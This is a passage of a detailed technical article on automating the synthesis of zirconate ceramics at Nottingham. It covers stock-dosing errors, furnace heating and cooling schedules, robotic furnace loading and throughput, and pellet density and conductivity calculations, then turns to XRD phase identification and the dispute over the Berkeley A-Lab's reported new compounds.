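Evaporation from a stock bottle makes every later dose too concentrated. Ayeche and colleagues measured losses of 1.6–1.8 mg a minute from their plate of small wells. An open 50 mL reservoir that lost water at the same rate would be about 5 per cent more concentrated after a day. Evaporation from the mixing vessel does not affect the composition, because the water has to be removed anyway.

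The stock solution may also have the wrong strength from the start. Gadolinium nitrate usually comes with six water molecules for every gadolinium atom, but it can absorb more from the air. An extra half molecule on average would make a solution prepared by weight 2 per cent too weak. Calibrating the dispenser would not reveal this error, so the chemist would have to heat a measured volume of the solution until only the oxide remained and weigh the oxide.

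### From a formula to three volumes

The zirconate (La0.5Gd0.5)2Zr2O7, for example, contains one lanthanum atom and one gadolinium atom for every two zirconium atoms. A mole of it weighs 590.6 grams, so a batch of 5 millimoles weighs 2.95 grams, enough for about three pellets like those the group made in 2025.

The volume of each stock solution is the amount of metal divided by the concentration. In *A statistical understanding of oxygen vacancies in distorted high-entropy oxides* (2025), the researchers dissolved lanthanum, gadolinium and other nitrates to give a total metal concentration of 1 M, so 1 M is a realistic strength for the stocks:

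- lanthanum nitrate: 5 millimoles / 1 M = 5 mL
- gadolinium nitrate: 5 millimoles / 1 M = 5 mL
- zirconium acetate: 10 millimoles / 1 M = 10 mL

If the gadolinium dose is 2 per cent short, at 4.9 mL, lanthanum's share of the A positions rises from 50 to 50.5 per cent. The total amount of rare earth also falls, from 10 to 9.9 millimoles, so there are 0.99 A atoms for every B atom. If the zirconium dose is 2 per cent short instead, the rare earths stay in equal shares, but there are 1.02 A atoms for every B atom.

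| Error | La / Gd share of A (%) | A atoms per B atom | Most oxide left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 / 50 | 1.00 | None |
| Gadolinium 2% short | 50.5 / 49.5 | 0.99 | 12 mg of zirconium oxide |
| Zirconium 2% short | 50 / 50 | 1.02 | 34 mg of rare-earth oxide |
| Gadolinium 2% short, lanthanum 2% over | 51 / 49 | 1.00 | None |
| All three 2% short | 50 / 50 | 1.00 | None |

The zirconium error changes only the balance between A and B. The gadolinium error mainly changes the mix at A, but it also shifts the balance half as much as the zirconium error does. It would change only the mix if extra lanthanum made up for the missing gadolinium.

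The change in the mix is almost harmless, since a 2 per cent shortage of gadolinium moves the radius ratio, which helps determine the crystal structure, only from 1.537 to 1.538. The balance matters more, because surplus metal may form a second compound. The leftover amounts in the table are upper limits, since the crystal can absorb some of the surplus as atoms in the wrong positions. Even so, 34 mg is more than 1 per cent of the batch, and unreacted lanthanum oxide can absorb moisture and swell, which could crack a pellet.

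If all three doses are short by the same percentage, the batch is smaller but its composition is correct, so the doses need to be accurate relative to one another. With the scatter that Angers and colleagues measured, the ratio of A to B would typically vary by about 0.15 per cent from batch to batch, far less than in the examples above. But zirconium acetate and the nitrates may flow differently, and a tool calibrated with only one of them could consistently dispense too much or too little of the others. This is a good reason to test several liquids, as the Nottingham team did, though it would help to know whether they included these salts.

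By the same arithmetic, a small error in one of the 5 per cent ingredients is unlikely to have caused the second phase in the two-phase ceramics, although Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that such errors contributed. A batch of this size needs 0.5 mL of a 1 M solution of each such ingredient, and an extra 20 µL drop would raise that ingredient's share only from 5 to 5.2 per cent. Leaving out the neodymium would lower the radius ratio only from 1.491 to 1.489, though it would also leave about 5 per cent too much zirconium.

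A balance under the mixing vessel would catch many dosing errors before the sample reached the furnace. If the gadolinium were 0.1 mL short, the robot could add the missing amount. *Accelerating Formulation Design via Machine Learning* describes a simpler approach. Some of the shampoo ingredients were too thick for the robot to dispense accurately, so the researchers fitted a balance and recorded how much of each ingredient the robot had added. At Nottingham, a record like this would let the active-learning software train on the composition the robots mixed rather than the one requested.

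## Moving samples through the furnace

Once the solution is mixed, a robot arm takes it to a furnace, where heat turns it into a ceramic. The Nottingham system automated this transfer, managed the cooling and retrieved the material. Neither AZoRobotics nor Attwood gives a temperature, heating rate or holding time for that run. The samples the group made by hand in 2025 spent about 22 hours in furnaces. Heating more samples at once would increase output much more than using a faster arm, which would save only a few minutes.

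### From solution to ceramic

The group's 2025 recipe has two heatings: calcination at 1,000 °C, which makes an oxide powder, and sintering at 1,600 °C, which fuses the pressed pellets. Chowdhury and colleagues describe no separate drying step, so the mixture apparently went into the first furnace wet. Four changes then follow as the temperature rises:

1. **Drying:** the water boils off at about 100 °C and leaves a sticky gel of metal salts and citric acid.
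2. **Combustion:** the gel ignites, typically at 200–300 °C, and the citric acid and acetate burn away.
3. **Oxide formation:** the remaining nitrates and carbonates break down over the next few hundred degrees.
4. **Crystallisation:** the oxide, poorly ordered at first, forms small crystals that grow as it gets hotter.

The first two changes release a lot of gas. In the 3-gram batch of lanthanum–gadolinium zirconate described earlier, about 20 mL of water becomes 34 litres of steam, and burning 3.8 grams of citric acid adds more than 9 litres of gas at 300 °C. The finished oxide would fill about half a cubic centimetre if fully dense. Gas pushing through the sticky gel makes it foam, and a sudden ignition can throw light powder out of the crucible. At the group's heating rate of 10 °C a minute, the furnace goes from 100 to 300 °C in 20 minutes. A slower start, or a crucible much taller than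 the liquid, would reduce the risk of losing material.

A spill from a well-mixed solution removes the same fraction of each metal, so it doesn't change the composition of the sample that spills, but it may change the composition of a neighbouring sample. If 1 mL of one solution lands in a crucible that holds 20 mL of another at the same concentration, nearly 5 per cent of the metal in the second crucible comes from the wrong recipe. Foaming is therefore a bigger problem when several samples share a furnace.

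### Why the heating and cooling rates matter

Cooling a sample too fast can leave it with the wrong crystal structure. *Synthesis and Characterization of Compositionally Complex (Gd/Ho/Er/Dy)2Zr2O7 Thin Film Combinatorial Library* notes that zirconates also take the disordered fluorite structure at higher temperatures. The lowest temperature given earlier for the change from pyrochlore to fluorite was 1,530 °C, probably for gadolinium zirconate, which only just forms a pyrochlore. If so, gadolinium zirconate is fluorite while the furnace holds it at 1,600 °C, and its atoms have to rearrange into the ordered pyrochlore structure as it cools.

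The metal atoms in gadolinium zirconate can become ordered only while they are hot enough to move. Those in YSZ hardly move below 1,200 °C, so that is a reasonable guess at the lower limit. At 5 °C a minute, a pellet takes 66 minutes to cool from 1,530 to 1,200 °C. At 50 °C a minute it would take less than seven, and some of the disorder might remain at room temperature. This fits the group's choice of slow heating and cooling for gadolinium zirconate. Chowdhury and colleagues also found that it sintered significantly worse than lanthanum zirconate, so they designed the schedule around it.

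Lanthanum zirconate is much further from the boundary and could probably cool faster without harm. The two-phase ceramics from the second round of the search are harder to judge. Refiring one of those pellets and cooling it more slowly would show whether the cooling rate contributed to the second phase.

Rapid heating or cooling can also crack a ceramic, because the surface changes temperature before the centre and the two expand by different amounts. For a flat pellet heated at a steady rate, the difference is

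ΔT = r × L² / 2D

where r is the heating rate, L half the thickness and D the thermal diffusivity. The group's pellets were up to 1.8 mm thick, with diffusivities of around 0.6 mm²/s. At 5 °C a minute, the centre lags behind the surface by less than a tenth of a degree. Even 50 °C a minute would give a lag of only about half a degree, so differences in temperature are unlikely to crack pellets this thin during normal heating.

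Shrinkage is a more likely cause. The group pressed its powder in a 12.7 mm die, and the finished pellets were about 10.3 mm across. A second press, which squeezed the pellet from all sides, caused some of that shrinkage, and sintering caused the rest. If one part of a pellet starts out denser than another, it shrinks less, and the pellet can crack or warp. Gas from unburned residue can also crack a pellet if the pores close before the gas escapes. Slow heating gives the gas time to escape.

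Rough handling matters little for a loose powder, which is ground afterward anyway. The sequence the university announced in October has no pressing step, so the retrieved sample was probably a powder or crust. Its recovery therefore doesn't show that the robots can handle a pellet without chipping or cracking it.

### What the robot has to do

A robot loading a furnace needs a sensor or a programmed check for each problem that a person would notice without thinking, such as a sticking door or a tilted crucible.

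| Step | What can go wrong | October demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Grip and carry the crucible | Liquid spills, or the grip slips | Automatic transfer |
| Open the door | The door sticks, or the arm moves too soon | Not described |
| Place the crucible | It catches on the edge, tips or lands off-centre | Automatic transfer, without details |
| Close the door and heat | The gel foams over, or the heater fails | Furnace processing, without a temperature |
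| Wait until it is safe | The sensor is cooler than the sample | Automatic control of cooling |
| Retrieve the sample | The crucible has stuck, or damages the gripper | Automatic retrieval |

Carrying a liquid limits how fast the arm can move. When a crucible accelerates sideways, the surface of the liquid tilts, and the tangent of the tilt angle is the crucible's acceleration divided by the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre per second squared, the liquid in a crucible 40 mm wide rises about 2 mm at one side. Sudden starts and stops make it slosh higher. Drying the sample first avoids the problem. At the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory in Berkeley, Rendy and colleagues dried their slurries at 80 °C before an arm took the crucibles to the furnaces. It is unclear whether the Nottingham system does the same.

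Heat also makes accurate placement harder. A robot arm can return to the same position within a fraction of a millimetre, but the things it handles change size with temperature. A stainless-steel handle 300 mm long grows by about 1.4 mm if all of it warms from 20 to 300 °C. That could make a crucible catch on the edge of a close-fitting slot, so the slots need some clearance or a sloping edge that guides the crucible in.

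Cameras and force sensors would help with placement, but their electronics have to stay away from the heat, and the glow of a hot chamber can overwhelm a camera. The furnace's own temperature sensor measures only one point in the chamber, and a thick crucible may still be hotter than that point when the door opens. A fixed extra wait is a simple precaution that the A-Lab has used.

### How Berkeley's robots load their furnaces

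The original A-Lab had four box furnaces with custom motors to work their doors. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe an arm on a rail that loaded up to eight crucibles on an alumina tray. After heating, the samples stayed in the furnace until it had cooled to 100 °C. The arm then took them out and waited another ten minutes. (Other researchers dispute whether the laboratory's products were new materials, but that doesn't affect how it moved them.)

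The later work by Rendy and colleagues used a different rule for cooling. The furnace stayed closed until it reached 300 °C, and then the door opened automatically to let the samples cool faster. A closed furnace cools more and more slowly as it approaches room temperature. In a simple model, the time it takes is

t = τ × ln((T₁ − T₀) / (T₂ − T₀))

where T₁ and T₂ are the starting and final temperatures, T₀ is the temperature of the room and τ is a time constant that depends on the furnace. If τ is two hours, an invented but plausible figure, a closed furnace in a room at 20 °C takes 2.5 hours to cool from 300 to 100 °C. Opening the door could save most of that.

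Opening the door at 300 °C should not change the structure of a zirconate, because its metal atoms stopped moving at a much higher temperature. The cold air could still crack a large ceramic tray. The laboratory would also need to keep people and cables away from the open door.

The same group in Berkeley built a version of the A-Lab inside a sealed, nitrogen-filled glovebox for air-sensitive materials. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* describes two robot arms with a rail between them, which lets them pass samples without being close together. An arm uses a custom stainless-steel handle to lift a rack of up to six crucibles into a furnace, keeping the gripper away from the chamber. Clamped metal lids limit evaporation and prevent cross-contamination. Samples stay in the furnace until it cools to 100 °C. Opening it at 300 °C would release heat into the small glovebox, making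 it harder for the air conditioning to hold the glovebox at about 24 °C.

| System | Furnaces | Places in each | Heating | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab (Szymanski and colleagues) | 4 | 8 | 4 hours at a temperature chosen for each target | Closed to 100 °C |
| A-Lab (Rendy and colleagues) | Several | Not given | 12 hours at 1,100 °C | Closed to 300 °C, then open |
| Glovebox A-Lab | 2 | 6 | 12 hours at a temperature chosen for each batch | Closed to 100 °C |

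These examples are close in temperature to Nottingham's calcination at 1,000 °C, but not to its sintering at 1,600 °C. The glovebox's nickel crucibles would melt at about 1,455 °C. Chowdhury and colleagues sintered their pellets in a bottom-loading furnace, where the chamber floor usually lowers for loading and rises for heating. A robot could place a tray on the lowered floor without reaching into the chamber, so this furnace might be easier to automate than an ordinary box furnace.

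Tohoku University's 2026 platform for making steel samples uses an induction furnace, in which a changing magnetic field heats the metal by driving electric currents through it. The platform takes about 800 seconds per sample, excluding heat treatment. Zirconates conduct electricity too poorly to heat this way, so a ceramics laboratory would have to heat a conducting crucible instead. Faster heating would not shorten the long hold or slow cooling that some zirconates need.

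### How often robotic heating goes wrong

*AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that runs the A-Lab and counts the exceptions, meaning hardware or software errors, in each kind of task. Of 403 runs in the box furnaces, about 20 had an exception, and the software could not recover from 17 of them.

| Task | Runs | With an exception | Not recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating in a box furnace | 403 | 4.96% | 4.22% |
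| Heating in a tube furnace | 27 | 22.22% | 7.41% |
| Grinding and recovering powder | 2,818 | 4.19% | 0.99% |

Heating in a box furnace failed permanently about four times as often as grinding, although grinding involves more steps. Fei and colleagues had written 15 error-handling routines for grinding and only two for heating. They attribute some of the heating and powder-dosing errors to worn hardware and others to communication faults that had not appeared in testing. They expect fewer failures as they add routines. The failure rate for tube furnaces, which heat samples in a controlled flow of gas, is based on only six runs with exceptions.

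A heating failure can also affect more samples than a grinding failure. Grinding handles one sample at a time, so its failures affected about 28 samples. Each box-furnace run can hold eight samples, so the 17 heating failures could have affected up to 136. Not all of these would be lost, since the samples may be unharmed if an arm fails to collect a finished tray.

The Nottingham recipe involves heating each batch twice. If each heating had the A-Lab's 4.2 per cent chance of an unrecoverable error, about 8 per cent of batches would need a person to step in. That is tolerable in a laboratory with staff nearby, but it would regularly interrupt a system meant to run unattended for weeks. Without a count of runs from Nottingham, nobody can yet compare its reliability with the A-Lab's.

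The A-Lab's software also records the furnace temperature during each run, which Fei and colleagues find especially useful for working out why a synthesis failed. Nottingham could use such records to investigate inconsistent pellets, like the three from the second round that had the same recipe but different diffusivities. If the three pellets' temperature records matched, the group could rule out the furnace schedule as the cause and look at the pressing or the powder instead.

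### Where the 22 hours go

The furnace time for the recipe the Nottingham group used by hand follows from its heating rates and holding times. Starting and ending at 20 °C:

- **Calcination:** 980 °C at 10 °C a minute takes 98 minutes each way. With the two-hour hold, the total is 98 + 120 + 98 = 316 minutes, or about 5.3 hours.
- **Sintering:** 1,580 °C at 5 °C a minute takes 316 minutes each way. With the six-hour hold, the total is 316 + 360 + 316 = 992 minutes, or about 16.5 hours.

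Together they take 21.8 hours, and the furnaces are heating or cooling for nearly two-thirds of that time. The real total is probably higher, because a closed furnace cannot keep cooling at 5 °C a minute all the way to room temperature. With the two-hour time constant used above, its cooling would drop below that rate at about 620 °C.

If an arm took two minutes to load or unload a furnace, the four moves needed for two heatings would take eight minutes. An arm twice as fast would save four minutes, about 0.3 per cent of the furnace time. Raising the sintering rate from 5 to 6 °C a minute would save 105 minutes, if the ceramic could tolerate it. Tohoku's 800 seconds is about 1 per cent of the time a Nottingham sample spends in furnaces, so a robot that did everything else that quickly would still spend nearly all day waiting for the furnaces.

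The glovebox A-Lab has the same bottleneck. A sample takes about 19 minutes to dispense, 20 to mix, and 37 to grind and prepare for X-ray measurement, but each heating cycle averages 21 hours. The A-Lab's software therefore reserves a furnace for the whole cycle but the arm only for loading and unloading, so the arm can work on other samples in between.

### More samples in each furnace

The number of samples a laboratory can heat each day is

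samples per day = 24 × f × n / t

where f is the number of furnaces, n the number of samples in each and t the length of the cycle in hours. The table applies this to the Nottingham recipe, assuming that the furnaces run without a break and can hold eight samples each, as at the A-Lab.

| Arrangement | Samples per day |
|---|---|
| One furnace for both heatings, one sample at a time | 1.1 |
| One furnace for both heatings, eight samples | 8.8 |
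| One furnace for each heating, eight samples | 11.6 |
| One for calcination and three for sintering, eight samples each | 35 |

Adding a second furnace less than doubles output, because sintering takes about three times as long as calcination and the calcination furnace sits idle until the sintering furnace is free. One calcination furnace can supply three sintering furnaces. With that arrangement, a laboratory could fire all 3,876 recipes for one set of five rare earths in about 110 days, compared with almost ten years for a single furnace firing them one at a time.

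Real laboratories do not keep every furnace place full. The original A-Lab carried out 353 experiments in 17 days, or about 21 a day, with room for 32 samples in its furnaces at any time. The glovebox version made 352 samples in 53 days, or fewer than seven a day, although its two furnaces could have heated almost 14 a day at 21 hours a cycle. Some of the gap may come from measurements that people still had to carry out and from waiting for results before choosing the next batch.

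With one or two furnaces, the other equipment at Nottingham is unlikely to become the bottleneck. Each glovebox sample needs 76 minutes of work apart from heating. Twelve samples, enough to fill both furnaces, take about 15 hours if processed one after another, which fits within a heating cycle. A third furnace would raise that to almost 23 hours, and the furnaces would sit idle until the robots finished. Working on several samples at once at different stations would shorten the delay, as would faster robot arms.

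Larger batches also bring little benefit to a search that chooses only a few recipes at a time. The Nottingham search selected two per round, and the group planned two pellets of each, so a round would fill only half of an eight-place tray. Choosing four recipes at once would fill the tray and give the model data on twice as many compositions in the same 22 hours of furnace time. However, the software would have to choose the third and fourth recipes before the results of the first two were available.

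Samples in the same furnace must also share a heating schedule. At the A-Lab, Szymanski and colleagues averaged the temperatures their software had suggested for a material's top five recipes so that all five could be heated together. The Nottingham group also used a shared schedule, which saves furnace time but is not ideal for every sample. Slow reactions were a factor in 11 of the 17 materials the A-Lab failed to make. Two more of the materials formed when people reground the original products and heated them to higher temperatures.

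In the glovebox campaign, a chloride of lithium, manganese and scandium had an ionic conductivity (how readily ions carry charge through it) of only 0.046 millisiemens per centimetre after heating at 450 °C, apparently because some ingredients had not reacted. The software raised the temperature in steps to 550 °C, and a very similar composition reached 0.144. A reasonable compromise for Nottingham would be to sort recipes by their radius ratio. Those near the pyrochlore boundary could share the slow schedule, while lanthanum-rich ones could share a faster one, provided that a few trial pellets still came out dense and free of cracks.

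## Measuring the product and identifying what was made

Before the active-learning software can use a fired sample, someone has to measure its thermal conductivity and check that it is a pyrochlore. The university's October release does not describe an automated way to do either. In the 2025 study, researchers pressed the material into pellets and tested them by hand.

### Turning powder into a pellet

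Loose powder is full of air gaps, so its thermal conductivity doesn't reliably indicate that of the ceramic. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore made dense discs. They ground the calcined material with ethanol in a planetary ball mill, whose jar spins while it circles on a turning platform. The mill ran at 350 revolutions a minute and stopped for five minutes after every ten to prevent overheating.

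The jar and the 2.5 mm balls were zirconia, so any material that wore off them added zirconium to the sample but no foreign metal. The extra zirconium could still change the proportions of metals in the sample. In the 3-gram batch described earlier, 10 mg of wear would raise the amount of zirconium by 0.8 per cent, as much as a noticeable dispensing error.

The first press shaped the powder into a disc in a die at 5 megapascals, a force roughly equal to the weight of a 65-kilogram person. The second applied 200 megapascals from all sides to pack the grains more evenly. The group wanted sintered pellets at least 90 per cent dense. To do this, a robot would have to fill a die evenly and move an unfired disc that crumbles easily, which is harder than carrying a crucible.

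### Density and porosity

The group found each pellet's density by weighing it in air and then under water:

ρ = A / (A − B) × (ρ_water − ρ_air) + ρ_air

A is the mass in air and B is the apparent mass in water. One of the first-round pellets, made with lanthanum, neodymium and gadolinium, was 10.24 mm across and 1.394 mm thick, with a density of 6.359 g/cm³. It must have weighed about 0.73 grams in air and 0.11 grams less in water. An air bubble of one cubic millimetre on its surface would change that difference by 1 mg and the density by almost 1 per cent.

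To calculate the porosity, the group also needed the density of a perfect crystal, which depends on a, the width of the repeating unit. X-ray diffraction (XRD) gives this width. Layers of atoms reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles, and for a cubic crystal

a = λ × √(h² + k² + l²) / (2 sin θ)

where λ is the X-ray wavelength, θ is half the angle through which the X-rays turn, and h, k and l are whole numbers that label the set of layers. The group used the peak labelled (622). The preprint's formula lacks the 2, which would double the width and make the perfect crystal eight times too light. This is presumably a slip in the writing, because it would leave every pellet far denser than a perfect crystal.

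Assume a width of 10.66 ångströms for this pellet, interpolated from typical values for the three simple zirconates. The repeating unit holds eight formula units of 589.1 grams per mole, so

ρ_max = 8 × 589.1 / (6.022 × 10²³ × (10.66 × 10⁻⁸)³) = 6.46 g/cm³

The porosity, φ, is then 1 − 6.359/6.46, or 1.6 per cent.

### From a flash of light to a conductivity

In the laser-flash method, a short pulse of light heats one face of the pellet while a detector follows the temperature of the other. In the simplest analysis, which ignores heat losses, the thermal diffusivity is

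α = 0.139 × L² / t½

where L is the thickness and t½ the time the far face takes to reach half its final temperature rise. The pellet's diffusivity of 0.836 mm²/s corresponds to about a third of a second. Thickness counts twice because the formula squares it. The measured thickness varied by 0.4 per cent, enough to shift the diffusivity by almost 1 per cent.

The conductivity of the porous pellet, k′, follows from

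k′ = α × C_p × ρ

C_p is the heat needed to warm a gram of the ceramic by one kelvin. The group did not measure it. It used the Neumann–Kopp rule, which adds up the heat capacities of the simple oxides that would combine to make the ceramic. With typical handbook values, the rare-earth oxides contribute about 108.5 joules per kelvin for each mole of zirconate and the zirconium oxide 2 × 56.1, for a total of 220.7. Dividing by 589.1 grams gives 0.375 joules per gram per kelvin. In standard units,

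k′ = 0.836 × 10⁻⁶ × 375 × 6,359 = 1.99 W/mK

The last step estimates the conductivity, k, of the same ceramic without pores:

k′ / k = 1 − (4/3)φ

For this pellet, k = 1.99 / (1 − 1.333 × 0.016) = 2.03 W/mK, which matches the published value.

An error in porosity carries through to the result, but how much depends on where the error came from.

| Error | Porosity | Corrected conductivity (W/mK) |
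|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 2.03 |
| Density reading 1% too high | 0.6% | 2.03 |
| Width of repeating unit 1% too small | 4.5% | 2.12 |
| Porosity wrongly taken as 10% | 10% | 2.30 |

A density reading that is too high raises k′ but lowers the porosity correction, and the two effects almost cancel. Nothing offsets an error in the width, which the formula cubes. Each percentage point of error in porosity alone changes the result by about 0.03 W/mK. The two first-round ceramics differ by only 0.13 W/mK, so an error of four or five percentage points in one of them could erase or double the measured difference.

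The five-element pellet's conductivity is less certain than reported. Chowdhury and colleagues give it as 1.903 W/mK, with a standard deviation of only 0.005. Yet they list the pellet's diffusivity as 0.729 mm²/s with a standard deviation of 0.051, or 7 per cent, which is equivalent to about 0.13 W/mK in conductivity. The 0.051 may be a misprint, since the other six pellets have standard deviations of 0.002 or 0.003. But repeating the calculation above for this pellet with typical values gives about 1.81 W/mK, and a diffusivity within the listed scatter would account for the difference from the reported conductivity. The five-element ceramic probably conducts less heat than the other, but how much less is unclear.

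### Two phases in one pellet

Chowdhury and colleagues did not calculate conductivities for the second-round pellets because their methods for heat capacity and density do not easily apply to two phases. The perfect-crystal density is the clearest difficulty because each phase has its own repeating unit. The (622) peak therefore no longer gives a single width for the repeating unit, and the group would also need to know how much of each phase was present.

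Thermal conductivity can still be estimated. The Neumann–Kopp rule adds up the heat capacities of the component oxides, so the result is the same however the atoms divide between the phases. The perfect-crystal density should also change little, because a lanthanum-rich phase is less dense than average and an ytterbium-rich one denser. Treating one second-round recipe as a single phase gives about 1.2 and 1.7 W/mK for its two fully pressed pellets, in line with the rough range given earlier.

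Such values would do little to help train the model, however, because its inputs describe a single material. XRD could show whether different amounts of each phase explain the gap between the two pellets.

### How X-rays distinguish pyrochlore from fluorite

A powder contains crystals facing every direction, so some are always at the right angle to reflect. The diffractometer sweeps through the angles and records a series of peaks. The Nottingham instrument moved in steps of 0.02° and spent 0.2 seconds on each, so a sweep of 80° would take about 13 minutes.

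Pyrochlore has all the peaks of fluorite and some extra ones. Its repeating unit is twice as wide, so each fluorite peak has a pyrochlore label with numbers twice as large: fluorite's (311) is pyrochlore's (622). Pyrochlore peaks with odd numbers have no fluorite counterpart, because halving them gives fractions. These extra peaks appear only if the A and B atoms, or the empty oxygen sites, are in order. For a repeating unit 10.66 ångströms wide and the copper X-rays that the group used, the formula above gives these angles:

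| Pyrochlore peak | Angle (2θ) | Fluorite peak at the same angle |
|---|---|---|
| (111) | 14.4° | None |
| (311) | 27.7° | None |
| (222) | 29.0° | (111) |
| (400) | 33.6° | (200) |
| (331) | 36.7° | None |
| (511) | 44.1° | None |
| (440) | 48.2° | (220) |
| (622) | 57.3° | (311) |

The extra peaks are weak, often only a few per cent as strong as the main ones, because they depend largely on the difference between how A and B atoms scatter X-rays. Atoms scatter X-rays in proportion to their number of electrons. A lanthanum ion has 54 electrons and a zirconium ion has 36, so the difference is large enough to see. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the order of atoms with similar numbers of electrons can be invisible.

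A mixture is harder to recognise, because fluorite adds no peaks at new positions in the pattern. It shows mainly as a split or a shoulder on the shared peaks, if its repeating unit is a slightly different size. Suppose the pyrochlore has a width of 10.70 ångströms and the fluorite the equivalent of 10.45. Their (222) peaks would be 0.7° apart and their (622) peaks 1.5° apart. The wider gap is a good reason to examine the (622) peak closely, as the Nottingham group did. If the two widths are almost equal, the pattern looks like that of a single, partly disordered pyrochlore with weak extra peaks.

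### Why software misreads mixtures

Most automated methods compare the measured pattern with patterns calculated from known structures. The usual check is Rietveld refinement, in which a program adjusts a proposed set of structures until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. A good fit shows that the proposed structures could have produced the measured pattern, but other structures might fit just as well.

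*Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes software that reports several explanations when more than one fits the measurement. It starts with one phase, adds others one at a time and refines each promising combination. In one test, chromium and manganese oxides produced a spinel, a common type of oxide crystal. Two known spinels fitted, with repeating units 8.435 and 8.479 ångströms wide. The refined width was 8.454 ångströms, which suggested a composition between the two, consistent with the ingredients.

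In a test on the products of 20 reactions, Dara accounted for every peak in 15 patterns. Jade, a widely used commercial program, did so in 7, and a human expert did so in 16. The expert had seen Dara's suggestions, so the expert's result is not fully independent. Accounting for every peak doesn't prove that the phases are right. In one case, Dara chose the wrong form of yttrium oxide because one of the right form's peaks coincided with a minor peak from another phase.

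Such overlap would be normal at Nottingham. Dara also groups phases whose patterns are more than about 90 per cent similar and continues its search with one phase from each group. Pyrochlore and fluorite versions of the same zirconate could easily fall into the same group. Dara would still list both, but a control program that read only the top answer could miss the alternative.

Accuracy falls as the number of phases rises. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MatDiffract*, tested a program that takes tens of seconds per sample. Its first answer was correct for 91.3 per cent of 875 single-phase patterns, 85 per cent of two-phase mixtures and 70 per cent of three-phase mixtures. The test included only 40 mixtures, so the last two figures are rough.

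Sample preparation can also cause errors in software analysis. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Dara sometimes fitted several spinels to a single peak. The researchers attributed this to crystals that had settled facing the same way, which makes some peaks too strong. Dara also missed small amounts of impurities. The AI agents that planned the experiments had access to the quality of each fit, which gave them some warning.

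### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The best-known test of automated identification is the A-Lab in Berkeley, where what the lab made is disputed. Its robots ground each product with a ceramic ball, sifted the powder onto a holder, flattened it and ran an eight-minute XRD scan. Robots can therefore do the XRD step without a person, although people still had to clean the holders.

A neural network identified the likely phases in the scans, and a second program refined them. Szymanski and colleagues had trained the second program on eight patterns from one lithium manganese oxide and tested it on three mixtures. This was narrow preparation for the A-Lab's targets, which covered 33 elements.

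In November 2023 the team reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets, a success rate of 71 per cent according to Chemistry World (2024). Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon objected on social media. In March 2024 he, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others published a full critique (Leeman et al.), in which they concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

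The critics examined 43 products, including two that had needed human help. The original paper classed 36 of these as full successes, and the critics found at least one problem with 35 of them:

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Very poor fit to the XRD pattern | 18 |
| Structure used for fitting differs from the one predicted | 8 |
| No evidence for the predicted ordering of atoms | 24 |
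| Compound already reported | 3 |

The most common problem resembles the one with pyrochlore and fluorite. The A-Lab took its targets from a database of calculated structures, in which every atom has a definite place. In real crystals, two metals often share one set of positions at random. The critics argued that in many cases the robots had probably made a known disordered compound, which the software misidentified as a new, ordered one.

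The magnesium nickel oxide Mg₃NiO₄ is an example of how to tell an ordered structure from a random mixture. The predicted ordered structure should have an extra peak near 21°, but the measured pattern had none. The repeating unit was also 4.203 ångströms wide, as expected for a random mixture of three parts magnesium oxide to one part nickel oxide, a well-studied material.

XRD was less helpful with five disputed pyrochlores made of lead, antimony and a third metal. Chemists had reported disordered versions in 1985 and 1986. In two of the five, the third metal was tin or indium, whose ions have 46 electrons, the same as antimony's, so the ordered and disordered versions of those two have almost identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues preferred the known, disordered version because it explained the data without requiring a new material. They had to reconstruct the A-Lab's measurements from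 published graphs, and they acknowledged that others might improve on their fits.

In December 2023, Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had already replied to Palgrave's first objections with further data supporting the results. Ceder accepted that a person could refine the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that the approach was worth publishing, but that a knowledgeable person would have to check the results until AI systems could handle atoms sharing positions.

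### What the correction changed

*Nature* later published *Author Correction*, which Dairaghi, in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, dates to January 2026. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes from 57 targets. Their re-analysis of the patterns by hand, which reviewers assessed, confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 compounds and was inconclusive for the other four, so the corrected success rate is 36 out of 57, or 63 per cent.

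Dairaghi gives a misattribution rate of 12 per cent, which matches the five compounds dropped from the original 41. That rate is too harsh on the software, since the correction lists four of the five as undecided and removes the fifth for a different reason.

The 36 confirmed compounds do not refute the critique, because the two sides used different criteria for success. In the corrected article, Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it produces the target in ordered or partly disordered form, and they note that many samples contained prominent by-products. Leeman and colleagues wanted evidence of a material that nobody had made before, and they considered the A-Lab's threshold of 50 per cent purity unusually low for the field. The correction supports the claim that the A-Lab can usually make a requested composition and recognise the main product. But the corrected supplement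 lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compounds for most of the 36, so the critics were largely right about novelty.

Nottingham's software would have an easier task in some ways, because the metals in the sample would be known and it would mainly have to choose among pyrochlore, fluorite, a mixture of the two and leftover oxides. But it would have to detect any second phase as well as the main product, because a second phase can change the thermal conductivity. It would also have to accept random mixing among the rare earths, which is part of the design, but flag any mixing of rare earths with zirconium.

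A slower scan of the useful peaks would help, because counting for ten times as long at each step reduces the relative noise by a factor of about three. At 2 seconds a step, scanning 2° around each of the (331) and (511) peaks and 3° around (622) would take about 12 minutes, which is short compared with the 22 hours in the furnaces. If the result were still unclear, the software could leave the sample's conductivity out of the training data until a person had looked at the pattern.

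## How much of the loop runs without people, and how much time it saves

The Nottingham robots can take a sample from solution to fired product, but the university's release does not show them closing the loop and gives no figure for the time saved. The A-Lab in Berkeley has closed a loop that includes a furnace, although people did some of the work there too.

### What the coordinating software has to do

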